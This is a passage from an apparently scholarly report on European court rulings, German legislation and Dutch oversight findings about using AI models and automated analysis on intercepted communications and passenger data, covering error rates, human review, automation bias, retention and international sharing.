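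The software does help identify targets. Before the screening, the odds that a given person is a target are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies these odds by 990, the 99% catch rate divided by the 0.1% rate of wrong flags. But the odds rise only to about 1 to 101, because the starting share of targets, known as the base rate, is just one person in 100,000.

That base rate is plausible. The Commission told the Court in *Opinion 1/15* that processing passenger data had led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers between the EU and Canada in a year, or about one in 157,000. Arrests are only a rough guide to the number of real targets, since some targets escape and some people arrested may be innocent.

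The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Targets caught | Others flagged | Flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,700 |
| Software catches only half the targets | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
| Software catches every target | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,700 |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 180 |
| Wrong flags rise to 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 16,700 |
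| There are 1,000 targets, not 100 | 990 | 10,000 | 9% | 1,800 |

The rate of wrong flags matters most for innocent people and for the analysts' workload. Cutting it to a tenth spares 9,000 people a wrong flag and saves analysts about 1,500 hours, while improving the software to catch every target finds just one more. For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one person in 100,000. An agency can lower the rate by raising the threshold for a flag, but it usually misses more targets as a result.

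The agency would also struggle to prove that the rate was so low. Suppose it tested the software on the records of 50,000 innocent people and got no wrong flags. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.006%, or 600 wrong flags among 10 million people. To show that the rate was below one in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 such records with no errors.

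More targets would improve the results just as much as fewer wrong flags. An agency cannot choose how many targets there are, but it can choose whom to screen. If it had good reason to focus on 100,000 people who included 90 of the 100 targets, the same software would flag 89 targets and about 100 others. Nearly half the flags would then be right, and the review would take about 32 hours, but the other ten targets would never be screened.

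The Court has taken different views of that trade-off. For flights within the EU, it held that a state without a genuine terrorist threat must limit screening to selected routes, travel patterns or airports. For flights to Canada, it accepted screening all passengers, because leaving out some groups or places of origin would make the system easy to evade.

On the invented figures, catching 99 terrorists would justify 1,700 hours of analysts' work. The intrusion on privacy is harder to justify, because analysts would examine about 100 innocent people for each target, and reading someone's emails is much more intrusive than glancing at a flight booking. The case for mass screening also depends on the catch rate. If the software caught five targets instead of 99, the agency would still have to examine 10,000 innocent people.

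Human review reduces the errors but does not remove them. If analysts correctly cleared 95% of the innocent people and confirmed 95% of the targets, they would pass on about 500 innocent people and 94 targets, so roughly five in six of the people they reported would still be innocent. Even this assumes that analysts judge each case themselves instead of deferring to the software.

These calculations describe a single screening. If the agency repeated it every day and each day's errors were independent, about 30% of innocent people would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the software would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly because of where they live or whom they contact, which would affect fewer people but more severely.

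An overall error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrong flags fall on a minority of 1 million people and half on the other 9 million. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the software is nine times as likely to flag an innocent member of the minority as an innocent member of the majority. Since the Court prohibits indirect discrimination, a passenger unit cannot rely on the overall rate alone to show that its criteria are lawful.

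The Court requires criteria to be "reliable" but has never set a maximum error rate, and it upheld a system in which most matches were wrong. But it also held that a passenger unit may not pass on a match if human review finds nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion. A flag with a 1% chance of being right would hardly be enough for such a suspicion. An authorising body also can't work out from a claim of "99% accuracy" how many innocent people the software is likely to flag.

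### Does the exclusion cover a model trained once?

Suppose a passenger unit trains a neural network on records of past smuggling cases, then uses the model for six months without changing its numerical settings. The model learned its criteria from data, but those criteria stay the same while it screens passengers.

Read literally, paragraph 194 allows the unit to use this system. The Court excluded systems that can modify their criteria without human intervention or review, and this one cannot modify its criteria. Its settings are fixed before the first passenger arrives, so they are pre-determined in the ordinary sense.

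The counterargument is that the Court's reasons still apply to a frozen model, because freezing it does not make it less opaque. A reviewer may be unable to tell why it flagged a passenger, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result. The criteria also came from training rather than from a decision by anyone at the unit, and officials may have reviewed only the model's test scores.

Legal commentators disagree about how far the exclusion goes, and some regard it as effectively a ban on machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, treats the exclusion as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. That reading could cover even a model trained only once, because the model develops the criteria during training. According to a 2023 article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the exclusion's exact scope is debatable,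 but the Court clearly insists on meaningful human involvement.

The literal reading of paragraph 194 is probably right, but it would do little to make most neural networks lawful to use, because the unit would still have to meet the judgment's other requirements. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, even if they may not see the criteria during the administrative procedure. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine both the criteria and how the programs apply them. The unit would have great difficulty meeting either requirement with a network that has millions of learned settings and no readable list of criteria.

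A simpler model could pass, because in practice it matters more whether people can examine the criteria than whether a machine learned them. For example, software might study past cases and propose a scorecard with ten factors, such as three points for a last-minute cash booking and minus two for a regular business route. An official might then read it, remove a factor that mainly affects one nationality, and approve the rest. Machine learning would have helped produce these criteria, but a person would have reviewed each one, and a judge could do the same.

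A passenger cannot learn from test results why a model flagged her, and the Court was concerned about her ability to challenge the result. Thorough testing, which a government might offer to make up for a model's opacity, would therefore not resolve that concern.

The literal reading is harder to apply when the unit retrains its model. If it does so every month and an official approves each version, there is some human review. But an official who sees only an overall error rate has not reviewed the criteria or their weighting, both of which the Court specifically mentioned.

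It is also uncertain whether the exclusion applies outside air travel, because the Court was interpreting a word in one directive. The Court's requirement of "pre-established" models in *La Quadrature du Net* and its concern for the right to an effective remedy, which the Charter protects throughout EU law, both support a similar rule for communications data. Two later cases about France do not settle the point. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2024), on linking internet addresses to people's identities, the Court required independent prior review in some situations and held that this review could not be entirely automated. EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling* (2026) reports a ruling of 19 March 2026 against French police data collection, but that case did not concern automated screening.

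### How the two courts differ

| | Strasbourg Court | EU Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers scrutiny | Capturing or storing communications, with the intrusion growing towards human examination | Making companies keep, analyse or hand over data; automated analysis is a serious intrusion in itself |
| When mass screening is permissible | For broad purposes, if the safeguards are adequate overall | For communications data, only during a serious threat to national security and for a limited time |
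| How strict the test is | States have wide latitude in choosing bulk interception and less in operating it | Every interference must be strictly necessary |
| Rules for automated criteria | None specific to AI | Specific, reliable and non-discriminatory; for air passengers, no self-learning systems that change criteria without human review |
| Reach into national security | Covers intelligence agencies' own interception | Mainly covers duties on private companies and data that the state collects under EU law |

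The two courts differ most in principle on how intrusive automated analysis is. For the Strasbourg Court, intrusion increases in stages and is greatest when an analyst examines content. For the EU Court of Justice, automated analysis of everyone's communications data is a particularly serious intrusion even before an official looks at the results. The EU court's approach fits AI better, since a model can reveal a great deal about people whose data no analyst ever examines.

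The courts also differ on the content of communications. *La Quadrature du Net* allowed automated analysis of traffic and location data, not of messages. In *Schrems*, a 2015 case about data transfers to the United States, the EU Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A government that wanted to use a language model to read everyone's emails would have to explain why that was not generalised access. The Strasbourg Court, by contrast, permits bulk interception of content if the safeguards are good enough.

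EU law is stricter than the Strasbourg Court's case law in some respects, but not on prior authorisation. The Strasbourg Court requires independent authorisation before bulk interception begins. For automated analysis, the EU Court of Justice requires effective review of the decision but does not clearly require that review to take place before the analysis begins.

*Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age*, an article in the EU law journal *eucrim*, points out that neither court has defined which information from bulk surveillance prosecutors may use in criminal cases. The EU Court of Justice has come closer to doing so. In a 2024 case about police access to EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, it held that a court must exclude evidence if a party cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a major influence on the court's findings. A defendant might use that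 rule to challenge an AI score that nobody can explain.

The stricter EU rules, however, have a narrower reach. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments argued that their intelligence laws fell outside EU law because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court rejected this argument for laws that require telecoms companies to process data. But it accepted, in paragraph 103, that the EU's rules on confidential communications do not apply when a state intercepts communications directly without imposing duties on those companies. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights then provide the main protection.

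This gives a government some reason to tap a cable itself instead of making a company analyse the traffic. The line between the two may be hard to draw if the law requires a cable operator to copy its traffic for the agency, because a challenger could argue that the operator is processing data under a legal duty.

EU law can still restrict an intelligence agency that uses data from another source. Belgium had allowed its intelligence services to use passenger records for general monitoring. The Court held in *Ligue des droits humains* that the directive permits the use of these records only against terrorism and serious crime, and that a state may not keep them in a single database that officials can also search for other purposes.

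The rules that apply to the embargo classifier depend on who runs it. If French law required a telecoms company to run the model on all its customers' emails, the government would have to justify the analysis of content and show that missile smuggling threatened national security. If GCHQ ran the same model on a cable it had tapped, neither requirement would apply, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The agency would instead have to satisfy British law and the Strasbourg Court's end-to-end safeguards, which contain no specific limit on what the model may learn.

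## Examination by analysts when software reads first

The safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Big Brother Watch* are meant to be strongest when an analyst examines intercepted material (paragraphs 328 to 331). An AI model can read, translate and summarise a message before any analyst sees it, so the agency may already have a conclusion about someone by the time the strictest rules apply.

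### Is it an intrusion if only a machine reads?

The British government argued that only the selection of a communication for examination was a meaningful interference (paragraph 324). Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, had made a similar argument in the *Washington Post* in 2005. He wrote that sifting by a computer does not invade privacy, because a computer "is not a sentient being", and that such sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers.

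This argument has some merit, because much of what people fear from surveillance is that a stranger will learn their secrets or that an official will act on them. If a program compares an email address with a list, finds no match and deletes the email, neither happens.

The Court nevertheless applied Article 8 to every stage (paragraph 330). Its principle that automatic processing increases the need for safeguards came from an earlier case about fingerprints and DNA profiles kept by the British police.

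That leaves open how serious an intrusion machine reading is, and paragraph 330 supports two answers. The Court saw the greatest need for safeguards at the end of the process, when a person's information "will be analysed" or an analyst reads the content of messages. Only the second case requires an analyst. A challenger could argue that a model which gathers information about the Lagos shipping agent has already reached the most intrusive point. A government could reply that the Court was describing the end of the process, which in the Court's own list of stages comes after selectors have been applied and an analyst has taken over.

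The Venice Commission study on which the European Court of Human Rights relied supports the challenger. According to the Court's summary, the commission considered computer analysis one of the important stages for weighing privacy against other interests.

In *Not So Grand*, a commentary published by the Information Law and Policy Centre in the week of the judgment, the legal scholar Nora Ni Loideain criticised the idea of a rising scale. She argued that earlier case law had treated access to intercepted data as a separate interference, and that the Grand Chamber abandoned that approach without explaining why. If an AI model's reading of the data is a separate interference, the agency must justify it separately, whereas on a rising scale the agency can more easily present it as a small part of something already authorised. The practical difference may be smaller than she suggests, since the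 Court still requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage.

### Limits that depended on human readers

In the system the Court examined, GCHQ's analysts could not read everything (paragraph 17) or open anything outside the index, and the agency could issue an intelligence report on a communication only after an analyst had viewed it (paragraph 385).

To open any of the material, an analyst also had to explain why access was necessary and proportionate, and whether less intrusive means could reasonably have produced the information. She had to note any likely intrusion on other people's privacy and how she would reduce it. Her access lasted for a limited period, and auditors regularly checked the records. Only vetted staff with regular training in the law could read the material.

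These rules suited a system in which reading was slow. Reading the embargo example's 10 million daily emails at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, the work of nearly 21,000 people on eight-hour shifts. An agency that can't employ so many readers has to choose what to open, and the rules governed that choice. With enough computing power, a model could read all 10 million. Unless the law treats the model's reading as access, nobody has to justify it message by message, and the first written explanation may come only when an analyst opens a result.

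No agency has publicly confirmed using a model in this way on everything it intercepts. The following example shows what the technology makes possible.

Suppose the Lagos shipping agent asks the Montreal buyer for early payment because his wife needs an operation. A model that reads all his emails might write: "Freight agent, short of money, wife seriously ill, probably arranging controlled exports." The note contains private facts about his family and an accusation that may be wrong. By the Court's description, his emails have not yet reached the examination stage, because no analyst has looked at them. But the agency already has a searchable record of his finances and his wife's health.

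An analyst may read only the software's summary of a message. The rule that somebody must view a communication before the agency reports on it was clear when viewing meant opening the message. If the summary is on her screen and the original is one click away, the agency might claim that she has viewed the original. That would be a poor reading of the rule, since nobody would have checked whether the message supports the accusation in the summary. Requiring her to open the original would help, but she could open it for a second and still rely on the summary. The rule would also have to say what she must check, such as whether the message really discusses controlled goods.

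Summaries can also protect privacy. Under the British rules, staff were to pass on an extract or summary instead of the full text where that was enough for the recipient. If a model's summary showed the analyst only that an email concerned family matters and contained nothing relevant, she would not need to read the email itself. The benefit depends on what the summary leaves out. In the older system, a person with access to the original could decide what to omit, but a model might now decide this for every message.

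### How Germany grades automated analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (1 BvR 1547/19, 16 February 2023) gives a much more detailed account of when machine analysis intrudes. The case concerned police databases in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg rather than bulk interception, though Hesse's system could draw on telephone traffic data and the contents of seized mobile phones. Hesse had bought the software, Gotham, from the American company Palantir in 2017. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to it and the police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of which aimed to prevent certain crimes before a specific danger had arisen. Hamburg had not yet used its power to conduct such analysis.

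The court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose personal data the software processes, and that this interference is separate from the original collection. German law normally restricts the reuse of data to the purpose for which the authorities collected it, with limited exceptions. The judges pointed out that this principle dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, which limited how much they could find out. Automation is meant to remove that limit, and the judges accepted this as a legitimate aim. They required additional justification, however, because software can build profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that manual searches could not produce.

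How much justification the police need depends on how severe the interference is. The court grades severity mainly by the data and the method. More data makes it worse, as does data about bystanders or data from serious intrusions such as telephone tapping. A simple check of a name against existing records is a mild method. The method becomes more intrusive if the software:

- searches for statistical patterns without starting from the facts of a case;
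- evaluates people instead of merely reporting matches;
- is prone to errors or discrimination;
- produces results that nobody can easily retrace.

Self-learning systems can be particularly intrusive, and the police may use them only with special procedural safeguards.

For a severe interference, the police need specific facts that point to an identifiable danger to something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. For a less severe one, either an identifiable danger or an interest of that importance may be enough. The ordinary rules on the purposes for which data may be used may suffice if the software reveals no more about people's lives than the authority could realistically have found out by slower manual work.

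That last test is helpful for AI because it depends on what the machine adds. Translating a single email would probably pass, since an agency could hire a translator, but reading 10 million emails a day would not, since no agency could realistically do it by hand. The table applies the German criteria to four possible uses of a model on intercepted messages. The gradings are analysis, as no court has ruled on any of these uses.

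| Use | Data | Method | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating an email that a strong selector picked out | One message | Converts the text without assessing the sender | Low, apart from the interception itself |
| Scoring 10 million emails a day for signs of embargo-breaking | Mostly messages of people under no suspicion | A defined task, but learned criteria that are hard to retrace | High, though lower if the system immediately deletes everything about unflagged emails |
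| Summarising a year of one suspect's emails | Many private messages, including some from his family | May infer his health, debts or beliefs | High |
| Looking for unusual people in all intercepted traffic | Everyone's messages and communications data | No specific starting point, and the software assesses individuals | Very high |

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg failed because they allowed almost unlimited data and methods without requiring an identifiable danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision on crime prevention. It let Hesse keep using its version under strict conditions until new rules were in place, but no later than 30 September 2023.

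Part of the Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning answers the objection that it is too early to regulate a practice no agency has confirmed. Its press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the lack of technology for unlimited analysis did not sufficiently restrict the powers. The judges had to assess what the law would allow. By the same logic, a government could not defend a law that lets a model read everything by saying that its agency has not yet bought such a model.

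The wording of such a law matters for the same reason. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, observed that terms such as "automated data analysis" in Hesse's provision could describe a simple query or a complex, opaque, self-learning system. The same words could therefore permit fundamentally different programs. Under the 2023 judgment, parliament itself must set the basic limits on data and methods, but it may leave technical details to the authorities if they document and publish their rules.

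The German thresholds would not apply directly to foreign intelligence, because the same court accepted in its 2020 ruling on surveillance abroad that such surveillance can in principle be lawful without a specific danger. The criteria for grading the analysis carry over more easily. In 2023 the judges cited the 2020 ruling for the point that neither legal protection nor oversight can work if nobody can find and correct a system's errors.

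### What German legislators have done since 2023

According to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026), the judgment prompted a wave of legislation by the federal government and the states, well beyond the two states in the case. Police in Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia use Palantir software, according to a Bundestag paper, and the parliament of Baden-Württemberg has approved its use there.

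Bäuerle reported that constitutional complaints against two of the new laws were pending by September 2026. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties group that brings test cases, has challenged Bavaria's law, arguing that it hardly restricts the type and amount of data. The group makes a similar argument against Hesse's revised provision. Rulings in these cases could clarify how precisely a law must limit the data and methods, which the 2023 judgment left partly open.

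Commentators think legislators have taken the permission more seriously than the limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the court's detailed suggestions for reducing the intrusion, especially by choosing which datasets to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, sees a problem even before the software runs, because the police prepare for analysis by permanently combining data about suspects with data about victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta considers this storage alone enough to make the laws unconstitutional, since they set no time limits or thresholds for it. An agency that kept AI summaries of everyone's messages in case they became useful would face much the same objection.

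In 2026 Germany's federal government proposed automated data analysis for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, calling it central to dealing with ever-growing amounts of data (Bundesregierung, 2026). Civil society groups objected that the drafts did not exclude AI systems that continue to learn after their introduction (Humanistische Union, *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*). Rohrbach (2026) wrote in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills also left important questions about human control, discrimination and legal protection unanswered. On 20 October, a Bundestag news item, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), still described the powers as planned.

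EU law places further requirements on the police. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) writes that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and considers many of the constitutional limits still unresolved.

The development closest to bulk interception concerns the intelligence services. A study by interface, a Berlin think tank, found that they had been expanding their automated analysis for more than ten years without specific statutory rules, and concluded that they fell short of the constitutional minimum. The services, by contrast, had long felt that they had fewer powers than their counterparts abroad, DW reported when the cabinet approved a reform bill.

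By mid-November 2026 the Bundestag had passed the reform, which includes new AI powers for the foreign intelligence service (BND) and the domestic one (BfV). In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) argue that the bill treats the urgency of Germany's changed security situation as a "magic formula" that excuses it from established requirements for responsible state decisions. They also object that it regulates the two services differently, although the domestic one deserves stricter control. This criticism usefully corrects the focus on foreign intelligence in the Strasbourg cases, because a domestic service can more easily act against the people it analyses.

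### Do human reviewers correct AI?

Courts and officials often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. EU law, for example, requires a person to re-examine automated hits. Janjeva and colleagues include human inspection among six factors for judging whether automated analysis is proportionate. Most of the public evidence on how well such reviews work comes from fields other than intelligence.

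A medical experiment gives the clearest warning about relying on software's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what was supposedly an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good medical AI was in 2023.

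Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to national security, identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained analysts, but it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could lead some reviewers to rely on it too much.

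A reviewer may also reduce accuracy by overruling a model that is right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and models have improved so much since then that the AI is probably the better of the two more often now.

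The analyst's presence is therefore weak evidence that errors have been corrected. An agency may still have reason to keep her when its model is more accurate, because an accuracy score does not measure her ability to take responsibility for a decision or to notice that an email is privileged or none of the agency's business.

Reviewers do not always defer to software. In Europe's passenger screening, staff rejected most of the software's matches. They were used to false alarms, and many matches came with a reason they could check, such as a similar name. The radiologists, by contrast, saw a system that was right ten times in a row before it made a mistake. Reviewers probably adapt to what they usually see. An agency should therefore watch for analysts who accept the rare errors of a mostly accurate model, or who dismiss a real target because most of the model's matches are wrong.

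Controlling when analysts see the software's output can make them less likely to accept its errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of giving AI advice to 199 participants. Some designs required participants to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

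Under the embargo model, the analyst could read the Lagos email and record her own view before seeing the score or summary. This would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A sensible compromise would be to allow summaries for the initial sorting but require this independent reading before any step with serious consequences, such as naming the agent in a report or adding his address to the list of strong selectors.

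### Does machine filtering spare innocent people?

Privacy is one argument for letting software read first. Suppose a complex query picks out 6,000 emails a day and analysts open all of them. If a classifier narrows these to 2,000, analysts no longer read the other 4,000. Most of those are about ordinary business or family life, and the people who wrote them would presumably prefer that analysts not read them.

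The German judgment partly supports this argument. The Federal Constitutional Court held that an interference is less severe if the matching takes only seconds and a non-match leads to no further police action. It took the point from its 2018 decision on number-plate scanners, which also held that a scan interferes with a driver's rights even if the plate matches nothing. Quickly discarding a message therefore reduces the intrusion but does not eliminate it.

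However, the argument works only if the software replaces human reading. If analysts have time for 2,000 emails a day, they will probably read 2,000 with or without the software. The software may direct them to more relevant people, which is an improvement, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose emails they read.

Summaries could increase the number of people an analyst learns about. In 400 minutes, she can study 40 emails for ten minutes each or read 400 summaries for one minute each. With summaries, she learns less about each person, but she learns something about the lives of ten times as many people.

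When a selector doesn't match an email, the system can discard it and keep nothing. But a model may also have produced a translation, a summary, a score or the list of numbers that makes search by meaning possible. If the agency keeps any of these, an analyst with a different question can find the person months later. The German court's more lenient view of non-matches would then be a poor fit, because later searches could still find the person.

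An error can also harm people when no human reads their messages. If the agency automatically adds the Lagos agent to a watchlist, border police may stop him although nobody has read his email. The German judges considered the analysis more severe partly because it could lead to further measures against uninvolved people. The Humanistische Union statement describes another harm, which can occur without any action against anyone. People cannot predict which lawful behaviour might produce a suspicious hit, so they may avoid contacting certain people or attending a demonstration.

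An agency that justifies a filter on privacy grounds should be able to support the claim with figures. It could count how many people's messages or summaries its analysts read each month, before and after introducing the model, and how many unflagged people the system kept any information about. If the first number does not fall, the model may still be worth using because it finds more smugglers, but the agency cannot claim that it has spared innocent people from having their messages or summaries read.

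## Retention, deletion, sharing and the training of models on intercepted data

An intercepted email that seems unimportant at first can still harm its sender months later if the agency has kept it. The European Court of Human Rights therefore examines how long a state stores intercepted material, when officials must destroy it and who else may receive it. AI models make storage, deletion and sharing harder to control, because a model trained on an email can retain information from it after the agency has deleted the email.

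### How long Britain kept intercepted messages

Under the British rules that the European Court of Human Rights examined in *Big Brother Watch* (paragraphs 400 to 405), GCHQ had to set a maximum retention period for each category of unanalysed material. The period was normally two years at most, and the commissioner who supervised interception had to agree to it. As far as possible, software deleted the material when the period ended.

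The government told the judges that the periods GCHQ actually used were much shorter:

| Material | How long GCHQ normally kept it |
|---|---|
| Traffic checked only against strong selectors, with no match | Not at all |
| Messages searched with complex queries but not selected | A few days |
| Messages selected for examination | A few months at most, unless staff made an exceptional case for longer |
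| Communications data that matched no selector or query | Up to several months |
| Intelligence reports that cited a message | Longer than the message itself |

The government argued that it needed to keep communications data for longer because analysts looking for unknown threats had to piece together many small items, some of which seemed worthless at first, and could not do so if the system deleted them within days. The Court accepted this, partly because there was a maximum period (paragraphs 419 to 423). But it objected that readers could not learn the actual retention periods from the code of practice. It held that Article 8 required the periods for communications data to be published, whereas it considered publication only desirable for messages.

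An agency could use the jigsaw argument to justify storing data for an AI model that maps social networks. Such a model can use nearly every record, so almost any of them might turn out to be useful. The only real limit on storage would then be a fixed deletion date.

British staff also had to securely destroy every copy of a message, and any extracts and summaries, once they had no permitted purpose for keeping it. That rule clearly covers an AI summary of the Lagos email, but its wording fits a score or a model's learned settings less easily.

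Sweden's signals intelligence agency could keep raw material containing personal data for up to a year, and had to destroy information about a particular person at once if it proved unimportant. But no general rule governed the deletion of material without personal data, although Article 8 also protects the correspondence of organisations, such as the foundation that brought the case. The Court wanted the law, at the very least, to require the deletion of intercepted data that was no longer relevant to signals intelligence.

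The gap did little harm in a system that stored messages, but it could matter more for AI. An agency might argue that a model's millions of numerical settings are not data about any particular person. If the duty to destroy material covered only personal data, the model would have no deletion date.

### Sending material abroad

Before 2021 the Court had given no specific guidance on sharing intercepted material. In paragraph 362 of *Big Brother Watch* it set conditions for sending the results of bulk interception to a foreign state or international organisation:

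- the sending state must have collected and stored the material in line with the Convention;
- its law must set out clearly when it may transfer material;
- it must make sure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, stores the material securely and restricts its onward disclosure;
- confidential material, such as a journalist's, needs extra protection;
- transfers must be subject to independent control.

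The Court does not require the recipient to protect people as well as the sender does, or the sender to obtain an assurance before every transfer. These concessions matter because some transfers are continuous. The other members of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could access some of the material obtained under GCHQ's warrants from their own systems. Britain met the Court's standard because its code required reasonable steps to check a partner's safeguards, and partners had to return or destroy the material when they no longer needed it. The commissioner's inspectors had also watched a demonstration of how partners requested access.

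Swedish law, by contrast, let the agency send intelligence abroad whenever it considered this to be in the national interest. The agency had no express duty to weigh the intrusion on privacy or to check how the recipient would protect the material. The government argued that intelligence services' shared interest in secrecy limits abuse. The Court rightly found this insufficient, since a foreign service can keep material secret and still misuse it against the person concerned. Swedish inspectors could not fill the gap, because they checked whether the agency obeyed the law, and the law did not require it to consider privacy before sharing.

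### Receiving material from abroad

A state could escape its own rules by asking a foreign service to intercept communications for it. To prevent this, the Court required a clear legal basis for such requests, the usual safeguards once the material arrives, independent supervision and the possibility of later review (paragraphs 497 to 499). It did not require an independent body to approve the request in advance.

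Four of the five judges who voted against the majority on this issue explained why in the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021). They asked why it should matter whether the authorities had intercepted the data themselves or had a foreign service do it. The majority had relied on the minister's approval of the requests, but the dissenters pointed out that the minister was not independent of the executive, the same defect for which the Court had condemned Britain's own interception. The majority had also relied on a rule against using requests to circumvent British law. The dissenters answered that a rule against misuse cannot also be the safeguard against it, because somebody has to make sure that officials apply the rule.

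That argument is hard to answer. The majority's best point was that Britain asked for the communications of specific people whom the minister had already considered, rather than data in bulk. This limited how many people a request affected but did not provide an independent check.

Another weakness in the British rules, and one that would matter more for AI, was that they protected incoming material only if it "identified itself as the product of intercept". The Court thought the same standards should apply to anything that could be the product of interception, but it did not reject the rules because of this gap. If the NSA gave GCHQ a model trained on intercepted emails, nothing in the model would necessarily show that it came from interception. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions had warned the Court that automation was already making it harder for intelligence services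 to evaluate material from one another.

### What the Dutch overseer found in practice

Deletion rules work only if an agency knows what it holds. The best recent evidence comes from *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), report no. 84 of the Dutch oversight body CTIVD, adopted on 11 June. It covers the bulk datasets of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD). These are large collections of data, sometimes running to millions of lines, mostly about people and organisations that the services are not investigating and never will. The services obtain them from informants, other public bodies, foreign partners and commercial sellers, or by hacking. British law has a similar category, bulk personal datasets.

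The CTIVD did not cover sharing with foreign services or data from cable interception, which falls under stricter rules. Its findings are good evidence of how two European services manage bulk data, but they do not prove that the services' interception systems have the same faults.

The overseer considered the legal safeguards adequate but found that the services had failed to carry out several of them. The use of bulk datasets had grown over the years and spread across many systems without central control. The rules divide datasets into three levels, and only certain teams and staff may use the two more sensitive ones. The most serious problem was that, in several cases, people could access the more sensitive data without permission or after their permission had ended, which was unlawful. The services had discovered and reported most of these cases themselves.

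The access logs showed who had retrieved which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to it at the time, because permissions changed and staff moved between departments. It was also difficult to tell from the logs whether someone had used the data they retrieved.

Retention rules depend on how a service obtained the data. If it used a special power, such as hacking, it must destroy the dataset after 18 months unless the minister extends the period. The minister can extend it by a year at a time, and the CTIVD can overrule an extension. If the service bought the dataset or got it from an informant, the head of the service only has to review whether to keep it, after 12, 24 or 36 months depending on its sensitivity. The CTIVD found that some of these reviews were late or had never happened, and that datasets under these looser rules were more often sensitive. It also found that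 the military service had been storing bulk data without a valid end date, and could not establish which datasets the data came from. The service destroyed the data during the investigation.

Some information remained even after deletion. Dutch law distinguishes between removing data, which moves them to an archive from which staff can restore them, and destroying them permanently. Before loading a dataset, technical staff make a "quickscan" of its contents and structure, and the services kept these scans after destroying the datasets. A few technical staff could also still access raw data about records the services had filtered out, for a disproportionately long time.

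The CTIVD warned that AI could make bulk datasets more useful and more intrusive, but it did not find that AI had caused the faults it described. In the cases it studied, staff looked up specific details about people, and the CTIVD saw no sign of improper algorithms.

### Thirteen recommendations and the ministers' reply

The interior and defence ministers, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), replied on 1 July in *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. An official memo attached to the reply calls thirteen recommendations an exceptionally high number for the CTIVD. The ministers rejected one of them outright.

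| | Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop bulk datasets from escaping recognition as such | Accepted; largely in place |
| 2 | Clarify the definition of a bulk dataset | Accepted for internal policy; the legal definition stays for now |
| 3 | Bring data together and strengthen central control | Accepted |
| 4 | Create a framework for deciding when to assess several datasets together | Rejected |
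| 5 | Treat data as non-public if their public status is uncertain, and clarify how much that status counts | Mostly accepted |
| 6 | Repair access controls for the more sensitive datasets | Accepted |
| 7 | Improve logs of access and of changes in permissions | Accepted, as far as technically feasible |
| 8 | Study automated ways to trace data from source to use | Accepted, with reservations about storage and complexity |
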